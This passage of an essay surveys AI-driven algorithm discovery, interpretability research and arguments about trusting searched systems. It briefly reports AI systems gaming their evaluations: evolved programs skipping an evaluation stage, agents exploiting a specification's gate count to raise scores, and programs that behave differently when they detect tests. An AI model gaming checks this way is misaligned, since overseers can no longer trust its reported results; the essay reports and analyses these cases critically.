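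In its summary, the group nevertheless credits the team of AI agents with a 7% improvement, presumably from the best run. The best run is a poor guide to what the method usually achieves, as it was with FunSearch's cap set.

### How the baseline changes the size of a gain

The Berkeley problem of balancing work between GPUs comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their subnetworks, or experts, for each piece of text. Some experts are much busier than others, so the software has to spread them over the GPUs and rearrange them whenever demand changes.

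A simple method sorts the experts by load and deals them out to the GPUs in a zigzag. With two GPUs and eight experts whose loads are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first GPU gets 8, the second gets 7 and then 6, the first gets 5 and then 4, and so on. Each GPU gets a total load of 18. Strict alternation would give the first GPU 20 and the second 16.

| Program | Time to rebalance |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's public code | 540 milliseconds |
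| Private code from an AI lab | 19.6 milliseconds |
| Evolved program | 3.7 milliseconds |

All three programs balanced the load about equally well. The evolved program was about 146 times as fast as the public code, but only about five times as fast as the lab's private code, which already used the zigzag. Someone without access to the private code could honestly have reported the larger figure. The smaller figure is also uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues give it as five times in their text and two times in their summary table.

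OpenEvolve found the zigzag without access to the lab's code, which the language models were very unlikely to have seen in training. But much of the speedup came from replacing Python loops with faster built-in operations on whole arrays. An experienced programmer would know this technique, so the gain partly reflects how little effort had gone into the public code.

The baseline for the transaction problem raises a different difficulty, because it was built for a harder task. Databases can run faster if they schedule transactions so that those needing the same data are far apart. When the search had to obey the published problem's restrictions, its best result was the published algorithm itself, which the language model had probably seen in training. When the researchers lifted the restrictions, the search found schedules that took 34% less time than the human algorithm's. But the human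 algorithm was designed to decide quickly and without knowing everything each transaction would do. With 500 transactions, it considers at most eight candidates for each place in the schedule, or about 4,000 in all. The evolved algorithm tries every transaction in every position, which takes about 250,000 trials per pass. The search was useful because nobody had published an algorithm for the easier problem, but it didn't beat an expert at the same task.

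### How the Berkeley searches failed

A language model classified the failures in 420 records from the Berkeley searches. In about a third, the programs crashed, didn't fit the evaluator or used too many resources. In roughly half, the programs ran but the search stopped making progress, for example by renaming variables over and over. In the rest, the programs ran but were poor algorithms. Some ignored a requirement, and others fitted the test cases too closely. When the task was to detect failures in a team of AI agents, some programs got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

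On one task, compressing a language model, the search only adjusted the constants in a formula that people had written. Each test was slow because it required compressing the whole model.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that code evolution suits small, self-contained pieces of code that a computer can test quickly and reliably. They don't expect it to work well yet on protocols that coordinate many machines, where a change in one place can cause a failure elsewhere. The successes at Google and in libc++ fit this conclusion, since they were all small components with a clear measure of performance.

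### The simplex method and its worst case

These searches measured performance on test cases meant to resemble ordinary use. Theorists more often measure an algorithm by its worst case, the most steps it could take on any input of a given size. An algorithm can do very well by one measure and badly by the other, and the classic example comes from linear programming.

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a total, such as profit, within limits on quantities such as labour and materials. The total and the limited quantities are each sums of variables multiplied by constants. Airlines use linear programs to schedule crews, and refineries use them to decide what to produce.

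The possible solutions form a shape with flat sides, and if a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better total. When no neighbour is better, it has found a best solution. Dantzig later recalled that he at first rejected the idea because moving along the edges seemed unpromising.

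In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published examples that make the method visit every corner. In a small version, the goal is to maximise 100x + 10y + z, where no variable can be negative and:

- x ≤ 1
- 20x + y ≤ 100
- 200x + 20y + z ≤ 10,000

Dantzig's rule changes whichever variable improves the total fastest per unit. Starting from zero, it increases x first because each unit of x adds 100 to the total.

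| Step | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 8,200 | 9,100 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Increasing z at the start would have reached the best solution in one step. With n variables, examples like this take 2^n − 1 steps. At a million steps per second, an example with 50 variables would take about 36 years.

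On practical problems, the simplex method usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are constraints. People used it successfully for 25 years before Klee and Minty found their examples, and people still use it.

### The ellipsoid method and its guarantee

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time. Its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, so no examples like Klee and Minty's can make it take exponential time.

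The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain a solution if there is one. It then repeats these steps:

1. Check whether the centre of the ellipsoid satisfies all the constraints.
2. If it violates one, cut the ellipsoid in half through the centre and discard the half where that constraint can't hold.
3. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

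The new ellipsoid is always smaller, but only slightly. With n variables, the volume shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2n) per step, or 0.5% with 100 variables. At that rate, locating a solution ten times more precisely in every direction takes about 46,000 steps, because the volume must shrink by a factor of 10^100. With 1,000 variables, the same gain in precision takes about 4.6 million steps, and each step updates a table of a million numbers.

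The basic ellipsoid method shrinks the ellipsoid at this rate on easy and hard problems alike, so it has little room to run faster than its worst case. The simplex method has a much slower worst case but rarely comes close to it, so it is far faster in practice.

An algorithm can have a good guarantee and also perform well. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar introduced a method that moves through the inside of the shape instead of along its edges. The methods developed from it, called interior-point methods, run in polynomial time and often need only a few dozen steps, although each step takes much more work than a simplex step. Modern software typically offers both interior-point and simplex methods, because each is faster on some problems.

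### What smoothed analysis explains

One explanation of the simplex method's success is that small changes to the numbers in a bad example usually make it fast to solve. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng made this precise with smoothed analysis, which adds a small random error to every number in a linear program's constraints and averages the running time over these errors. The smoothed running time is this average for the linear program that makes it largest.

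Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time of one version of the simplex method is polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors. Nearly all the problems close to Klee and Minty's examples are much easier than the examples themselves. This result is stronger than showing that the method is fast on random problems, because it applies near every problem, including highly structured ones.

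However, the original bound grew as n^86 × d^55 ÷ σ^30. For 100 variables, 200 constraints and errors of 0.01, this comes to about 10^368. A problem of that size has fewer than 10^59 corners, so the bound is too large to be useful.

*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts, 2025) lowered the bound on the number of steps to d^2.75 × (ln n)^1.75 ÷ √σ. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound is about 60 million steps for the same problem, while a real solver might need a few hundred. The theory therefore explains why the method usually avoids exponential time, but not why it is so fast.

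The theory also differs somewhat from practice. In real linear programs, most of the numbers are exactly zero, because a constraint on one factory doesn't involve the others. Random errors would turn those zeros into small non-zero numbers. The proofs also cover a special rule for choosing the next corner, which differs from the rules in commercial software.

### The linear programming results of November 2026

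In November 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to what *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization.

The first solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means that the limit on its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. The guarantees for ellipsoid and interior-point methods allow more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits.

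The other is a disproof, verified by a computer proof checker, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that a path of edges connects any two corners of a shape with flat sides, with a length at most polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. The simplex method follows edges from corner to corner. On the shapes in the disproof, even the shortest path between some corners is too long, so no rule for choosing the next corner can make the ordinary simplex method polynomial on every problem. Researchers had hoped for 50 years that a cleverer rule would avoid the trouble Klee and Minty found.

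I don't expect either result to change practice soon. Most software stores numbers with about 16 decimal digits, so removing the dependence on the number of digits does little for ordinary users. A strongly polynomial running time can also have an arbitrarily large exponent or constant factor. People who kept using the simplex method after 1972 have no new reason to stop, because the disproof concerns special shapes and not the problems they solve. The new algorithm may contain ideas that lead to faster software, as Karmarkar's did.

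### A shortest-path algorithm that wins on paper

An algorithm that AI agents found, reported in September 2026, shows the same conflict. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, asked ten copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to improve on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. According to 网易's *震撼，Opus 5.5首次颠覆Dijkstra算法最短路径！* (2026), the agents worked for 15 hours and posted 733 messages on a shared board, proposing ideas, checking each other's work for errors and warning of dead ends. They produced an algorithm called C-HD and a 289-file proof, which the proof assistant Lean accepted.

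Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest unprocessed point and checks its outgoing connections. With n points and m connections, its running time grows as m + n log n, where the n log n comes from keeping the waiting points in order of distance. In 2025 researchers reduced the growth to m × (log n)^(2/3), which is better when there are very few connections per point. When there are very many, Dijkstra's bound is essentially proportional to m, and no algorithm can do much better because it has to read every connection.

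The agents targeted the range in between, where Dijkstra's bound was still the best. C-HD marks a set of pivot points instead of always picking the nearest point, and runs limited local searches from the points it has reached. It improves on Dijkstra's bound for some fairly sparse networks. But in timed tests, it reportedly ran 1.4 to 2.8 times slower than Dijkstra's algorithm.

The 2025 formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the formulas give exact step counts, with logarithms to base 2. On a road network with a million junctions and two million connections, Dijkstra's algorithm takes 2 million + 1 million × 19.9, or about 21.9 million steps. The newer algorithm takes 2 million × 7.35, or about 14.7 million, a third fewer. But if each of its steps takes three times as long as one of Dijkstra's, its run is equivalent to 44 million of Dijkstra's steps and takes twice as long.

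Larger networks favour the algorithm with the better growth rate, but the advantage increases very slowly. With two connections per junction, it overtakes Dijkstra's algorithm at these sizes:

| Time per step compared with Dijkstra's | Junctions needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 1.4 million |
| 2 times | About 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 3 times | About 10^63 |

The last figure is far more than the number of atoms on Earth. The 48-product scheme for multiplying matrices had a similar problem before people reduced the number of additions it uses.

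Dijkstra's bound also overstates the algorithm's usual work. The bound is calculated as if a large share of the junctions were waiting at once, but on a road network only those around the edge of the explored area wait. If 2,000 are waiting, putting them in order takes about 11 steps per junction instead of 20, and the total falls to about 13 million steps. That is less than the newer algorithm's 14.7 million, even if a step takes the same time in both.

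Vals AI instructed the agents to improve theoretical complexity substantially and to give a complete proof in Lean, so a slower program could still succeed. If the evaluator had timed programs on road maps, as the Berkeley searches did on test workloads, it would have rejected C-HD. So whether C-HD outperformed Dijkstra's algorithm depends on whether one measures worst-case growth or typical running time.

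## What people could explain afterwards, and what trust requires

People often learn why a method works only after they start using it, and sometimes they never do. A few lines of algebra can explain AlphaDev's swap move. Thompson never established exactly how the unconnected cells influenced his evolved chip, and DiscoRL's developers can describe what its predictions track but can't explain why the rule works so well. Some widely accepted post-hoc explanations have also turned out to be wrong.

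### What Lion turned out to be solving

Lion changes every weight by the same amount at each step and also applies weight decay. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023), Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues proved that this combination minimizes the training loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

The limit is easy to derive. Suppose the weight decay is 1, the learning rate is 0.0001 and a weight has grown to 3. Weight decay reduces the weight by 0.0001 × 1 × 3 = 0.0003. The sign step can increase it by at most 0.0001, so the weight falls by at least 0.0002. Any weight above 1 also shrinks, so the limit is 1. With a weight decay of 0.6, which worked best for Lion in the language-model tests, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

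Proving that Lion lowers the loss within these limits is harder, because momentum can make the loss rise for a while. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a measure that combines the loss, the weights and the momentum, and that keeps falling when training is idealised as a continuous process.

Their proof explains what the weight decay setting does, but not Lion's performance. Xie and Li showed in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) that if AdamW converges to a solution when run with exact gradients, that solution obeys the same kind of limit, so this shared property can't explain the differences between the two optimizers. The proof also doesn't predict how much Lion should gain from its main new feature, which was using one blend of gradients for the step and another for the stored momentum.

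### Batch normalization and its first explanation

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015, and they had a reason to expect their design to work. For each neuron, the method takes the values from a batch of training examples, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then applies a scale and a shift that it learns during training.

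Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer has to keep adapting because the layers before it keep changing its inputs. They called this "internal covariate shift" and expected training to go faster if the inputs were more stable. With batch normalization, one image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps, and the method soon became standard.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation by deliberately restoring the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. They added random noise after each normalization, with an average and spread that changed at every training step. The layers' inputs became less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as fast as one with ordinary batch normalization.

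They proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so larger steps are safe. Their measurements supported this, and they proved a version of it for simple cases. Other ways of rescaling the values worked about as well, which is also consistent with it. But this explanation, like the one for Lion, came after the results it accounts for, and it may be incomplete.

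People kept using the method after its explanation failed because they had always relied on tests. Having a reason for a design is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, unless someone has tested the reason separately from the method.

### The alchemy debate

Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, said in a speech at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017 that machine learning had become alchemy, and he used batch normalization as an example. He and Benjamin Recht, who later co-wrote the random search study on simulated robots, were receiving an award for a 2007 paper.

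Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had worked in some ways. Alchemists advanced metallurgy, dyeing and glassmaking, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He accepted trial and error as the basis for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would give researchers reliable parts to build with.

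Yann LeCun, then the director of Facebook AI Research, replied within days that he fundamentally disagreed, arguing that engineering has usually come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood aerodynamics well. He also warned that insisting on theory first had already done harm, when researchers neglected neural networks for more than a decade despite good experimental results.

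LeCun's examples make a strong case against waiting for theory before building anything, but they don't address Rahimi's concern about where people use what they build. For example, exploding steam boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. LeCun also lists only inventions that succeeded, not those that failed because nobody understood them.

Rahimi and Recht later clarified that they wanted more rigour, not necessarily more theory. The 2018 test of batch normalization is a good example of this rigour. The experiment was designed so that it could disprove the accepted explanation, and it needed no new mathematics.

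### A network that adds by rotating

Researchers can sometimes recover a complete algorithm from a trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It first memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. After many more passes through the same examples, it suddenly became almost perfect on the other 70% too.

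A clock gives the basic idea of the method the network had learned. Seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 240 + 210 = 450 degrees, which points in the same direction as 90 degrees. The network does something similar on several dials at once, each with its own speed k:

1. It turns the two numbers a and b into angles, x = 360ka/113 and y = 360kb/113 degrees, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
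2. It combines them using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, with angle z = 360kc/113, it computes cos(x + y − z), which is largest when the angles match.
4. It adds up the results from all the dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers land almost on top of the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail mainly used five speeds. This table shows the scores for an answer that is too high by 8, if every dial counts equally:

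| Speed k | Right answer | Answer too high by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

The dial with speed 14 can hardly tell the two answers apart, but the other dials settle the matter.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening in the network. Performance collapsed when they removed the components for the five speeds, but removing everything else from the relevant calculations did not hurt it. They also found that the rotation method had been forming gradually, long before the sudden jump in test accuracy, so test scores alone would not have revealed it.

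This is about as good as after-the-fact explanation gets, but the task was tiny and the researchers already knew the mathematics of addition. The explanation also may not apply to other networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a slightly different structure can learn a different procedure for the same task, one that averages the two inputs' positions on a circle instead of adding their angles.

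### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is far larger than the addition network, and nobody has written out its algorithm. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract individual chess ideas that people could learn.

Researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rated lower. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the better lines from the worse ones. Each direction was a candidate concept, with example positions but no name or description.

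Two further checks eliminated most of the candidate concepts. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on some of a concept's examples and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in other examples. They also required that the concept fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, to avoid rediscovering familiar ideas.

Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to other puzzles, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster saw only 36 or 48 puzzles in the whole study, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The study also had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles.

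Better play doesn't show that the grandmasters understood the ideas as AlphaZero uses them. Their comments suggested some explicit understanding, but it is hard to tell how complete it was, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. Chess players can also learn to use a pattern without being able to put it into words.

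According to the same summary, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". A chess player may be satisfied with winning more games, but much of the point of physics is to understand the answer. Krenn still thinks that new tools, perhaps built with AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

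### Are most neurons understandable?

Researchers who study language models had largely given up on explaining them neuron by neuron, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead.

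In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to produce some of it. The essay attributes the hard-to-read neurons in InceptionV1 mostly to flaws in the network's structure. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary structural improvements, with the same size and training data.

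The essay also describes how neurons in language models develop new functions from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons as interpretable. But the 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and it depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses the audit includes. Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

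Several researchers objected to the essay. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, also disputes Cammarata's claim.

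Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because it is much easier to recognise what a neuron responds to than to explain what the network does with it. In the addition network, a researcher could label every neuron with its dial speed and still not know that the network adds angles. Small gaps also add up, so if people understand 97% of neurons and a calculation depends on 30 of them, chosen independently, they have only a 40% chance of understanding all 30.

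The range of inputs matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by a LessWrong user called testingthewaters, mentions a follow-up result from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. The post then notes that people originally wanted interpretability so they could anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Average loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to such behaviour, because activations that hardly matter on average might matter a great deal for one unusual request.

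Practical tests avoid some of the argument about what counts as understanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour by changing its neurons directly worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through extra training. These results show that the explanations are useful, but not that they are complete enough to rule out a dangerous behaviour.

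### Flint's case for automating design

Flint's argument about search and design is ultimately about trust. It has three steps:

1. Search produces systems that have no simple and accurate description, because nothing in the process rewards having one.
2. Without such a description, people can judge a system only by testing it from the outside, and this is not enough for a complex system.
3. People will be tempted to deploy these systems anyway because they work so well. Researchers should therefore automate design until it can compete with search.

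The first step is too strong as a general rule. Gradient descent found a short, exact method for modular addition, and the searches behind AlphaDev and Lion produced results that people could simplify or explain. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), by the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, gives a reason to expect more such cases. Many models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and Rudin argues that at least one of them is often simple enough to understand. Researchers can search for that model directly. But Rudin's best examples are short lists of rules for tasks such as predicting arrests, and nobody has found a comparably simple model that can hold a conversation.

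Flint's first step fits most large neural networks so far. Explaining a network that can only add took substantial work, and language models have billions of weights. If Cammarata is right about neurons, people can start from readable parts, but they will still have to work out how the parts fit together.

To support the second step, Flint imagines training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers. The network passes every test, but a single mistake in use would kill many people. Any set of tests has a longest list, and nothing guarantees that the network will work on a longer one. Flint would want to examine how the network works internally before relying on it. Regulators similarly approve aircraft based on both test flights and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

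People sometimes trust complex things mainly because of tests. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they work, relying on trials and experience. But patients' bodies work in much the same way from year to year, so past results are a good guide. Tests are less reliable when conditions change or a system behaves differently under test. Ofria's self-copying programs, for example, evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Flint's second step is therefore strongest for systems that face new situations or can detect tests.

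### Can automated design compete?

Commenters on Flint's essay questioned the third step. One objected that search was far outperforming design in AI and that the field had no history of competitive designs to build on. That commenter thought it wiser to prepare for dangerous searches to happen anyway, but saw some hope for design if AI systems became the designers, because design could then also use large amounts of computing power.

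This objection was well founded when Flint's essay appeared in 2020, and it still applies to building a capable language model. It is less convincing for architectures and optimizers. People designed the transformer. Muon, an optimizer developed through both theory and trial, beat Lion when the two were tuned equally.

Another objection is that automating design may be as hard as building AI, because design draws on nearly everything people can do. Flint accepts that this is possible but answers that automated design would only have to match what machine learning can already produce. That is easier than matching human designers at everything, but it gets harder as machine learning improves.

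Others pointed out that engineers also build prototypes, watch them fail and try again, and that most products work partly because of the reasoning and partly because of the tests. Flint replies that designers use failed tests differently. When Flint's own code fails, Flint usually finds a general mistake, such as not realising that another program sometimes returns nothing, and corrects both the code and the mental picture of how it works. A search records a lower score and tries another candidate. That was a fair description of searches in 2020, but some code-evolution systems, such as GEPA, now use written explanations of failures too. These explanations may be false, as Smith's experiments with DNA patterns suggest, so the difference is smaller but still exists.

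Flint also considers searching for a system and its explanation together, but the explanation is hard to score. A person can judge whether it is convincing, but a search that rewards convincing explanations will produce them whether or not they are accurate. Mathematical proofs are an exception because a computer can check whether they are valid.

### Testing, proof and explanation

People can have at least three kinds of grounds for trusting a method:

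| Grounds | What they can establish | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often the method fails in conditions like those tested | Failures are rare, conditions change, or the method behaves differently under test |
| Proof | That an exact statement is true for every permitted input | The statement leaves out something people care about |
| Explanation | What produces the behaviour, and therefore where it may break down | The explanation is wrong or covers only part of the method |

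It takes many tests to show that a system very rarely fails. If it passes all n independent tests, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million successful tests, and the result applies only to uses that resemble the tests.

Proof has no such limit, but it doesn't always provide insight, as with the three-number sorting networks. Explanation helps most with conditions that nobody has tested. Someone who knows that a circuit depends on signals leaking between neighbouring cells can predict that it may fail on a different chip. But people can easily believe a false explanation, as they did with batch normalization, so explanations need testing too.

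### Quantum programs that are too large to test

Some programs can't be tested because no machine can run them. Quantum computers with thousands of reliable qubits don't exist yet, and ordinary computers can't simulate them in general. Describing the state of n qubits can take 2^n numbers, which is about 10^15 for 50 qubits and 10^1306 for 4,338.

*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by focusing on circuits for ordinary calculations, which are easier to check. Language models proposed circuits, and a separate evaluator verified and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the resulting circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best earlier ones.

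In November 2026, Google DeepMind used proof to go beyond what anyone could test. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describe a process with four main steps:

1. Researchers write a specification in Lean. It states exactly what the program must do and how to count its cost, and leaves gaps for the program and the proofs.
2. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill the gaps. They get general instructions to reduce the cost, but no ideas specific to the problem.
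3. A separate program checks that the proofs are valid and that the agents haven't changed the specification.
4. The teams share verified programs, partial proofs and dead ends on a wiki, and discuss unproved ideas at scheduled conferences.

The table shows the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates for the programs they found. T gates are a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

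| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating an arcsine | Over 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | Over 290 times |
| Simulating how fusion fuel slows a particle | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Simulating a light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

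Proof contributed least to the largest reduction, which was in the resources needed for the arcsine circuit. The agents first worked with a restricted kind of circuit that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and this alone reduced the resources by a factor of about 260 compared with the earlier version. With Lean, they could then use a wider range of operations, which reduced the resources by another 11%. The three simulations are better evidence for the value of proof, since nobody could have tested those programs.

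In the fusion problem, a fast particle moves through 218 electrons and 216 protons. The earlier method had to allow for states that can't occur in nature, such as many electrons in the same place. The agents' program places the electrons on a grid, where a law of physics allows at most two at each point. This cut the number of simulation steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needed 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also used 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the 11.8-fold saving.

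Shirobokov and colleagues could explain this idea after the run, but nobody had to understand it before trusting that the program met its specification. Similarly, one team of agents proved helper results that a second team imported and a third used in its fusion program, without anyone checking the proofs by hand. An agent using a proved result needs to know what the result states, but not how the proof works. A proved result comes close to Flint's idea of a part with a simple, accurate description, and the proof checker guarantees the accuracy. The work is therefore one of the best examples so far of automated design, at least for the parts of a program that have exact descriptions.

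A proof guarantees only what the specification states. Some agents exploited how the specification counted one type of gate, improving their official score without improving the circuit, and people had to correct the rules. The proofs were valid, but like GenProg's empty list, the results met the stated requirement without achieving what people intended.

Lean also can't prove that the specification describes the physical world. It can prove that a program simulates given equations to within a stated error, but not that real fusion fuel obeys those equations. People also have to choose how to measure the resources a program uses. Qubits will probably be scarcer than gates on early machines, so people may prefer a program that uses fewer qubits even if its overall score is worse. All three simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers are likely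 to have.

For many machine learning systems, nobody can write the specification. A sorted list has an exact definition, but a picture of a cat doesn't, and neither does a helpful or honest answer. Researchers can prove narrower statements about a classifier, such as that changing a few pixels slightly won't change its answer for a particular picture, but this doesn't show that the answer was right.

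The Alignment Research Center is working on something between proof and testing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail badly. In principle, this could detect a danger that had never appeared in any test. The methods it needs are still open research problems, and the estimate requires a description of the inputs the model will receive and a definition of what counts as failing badly.
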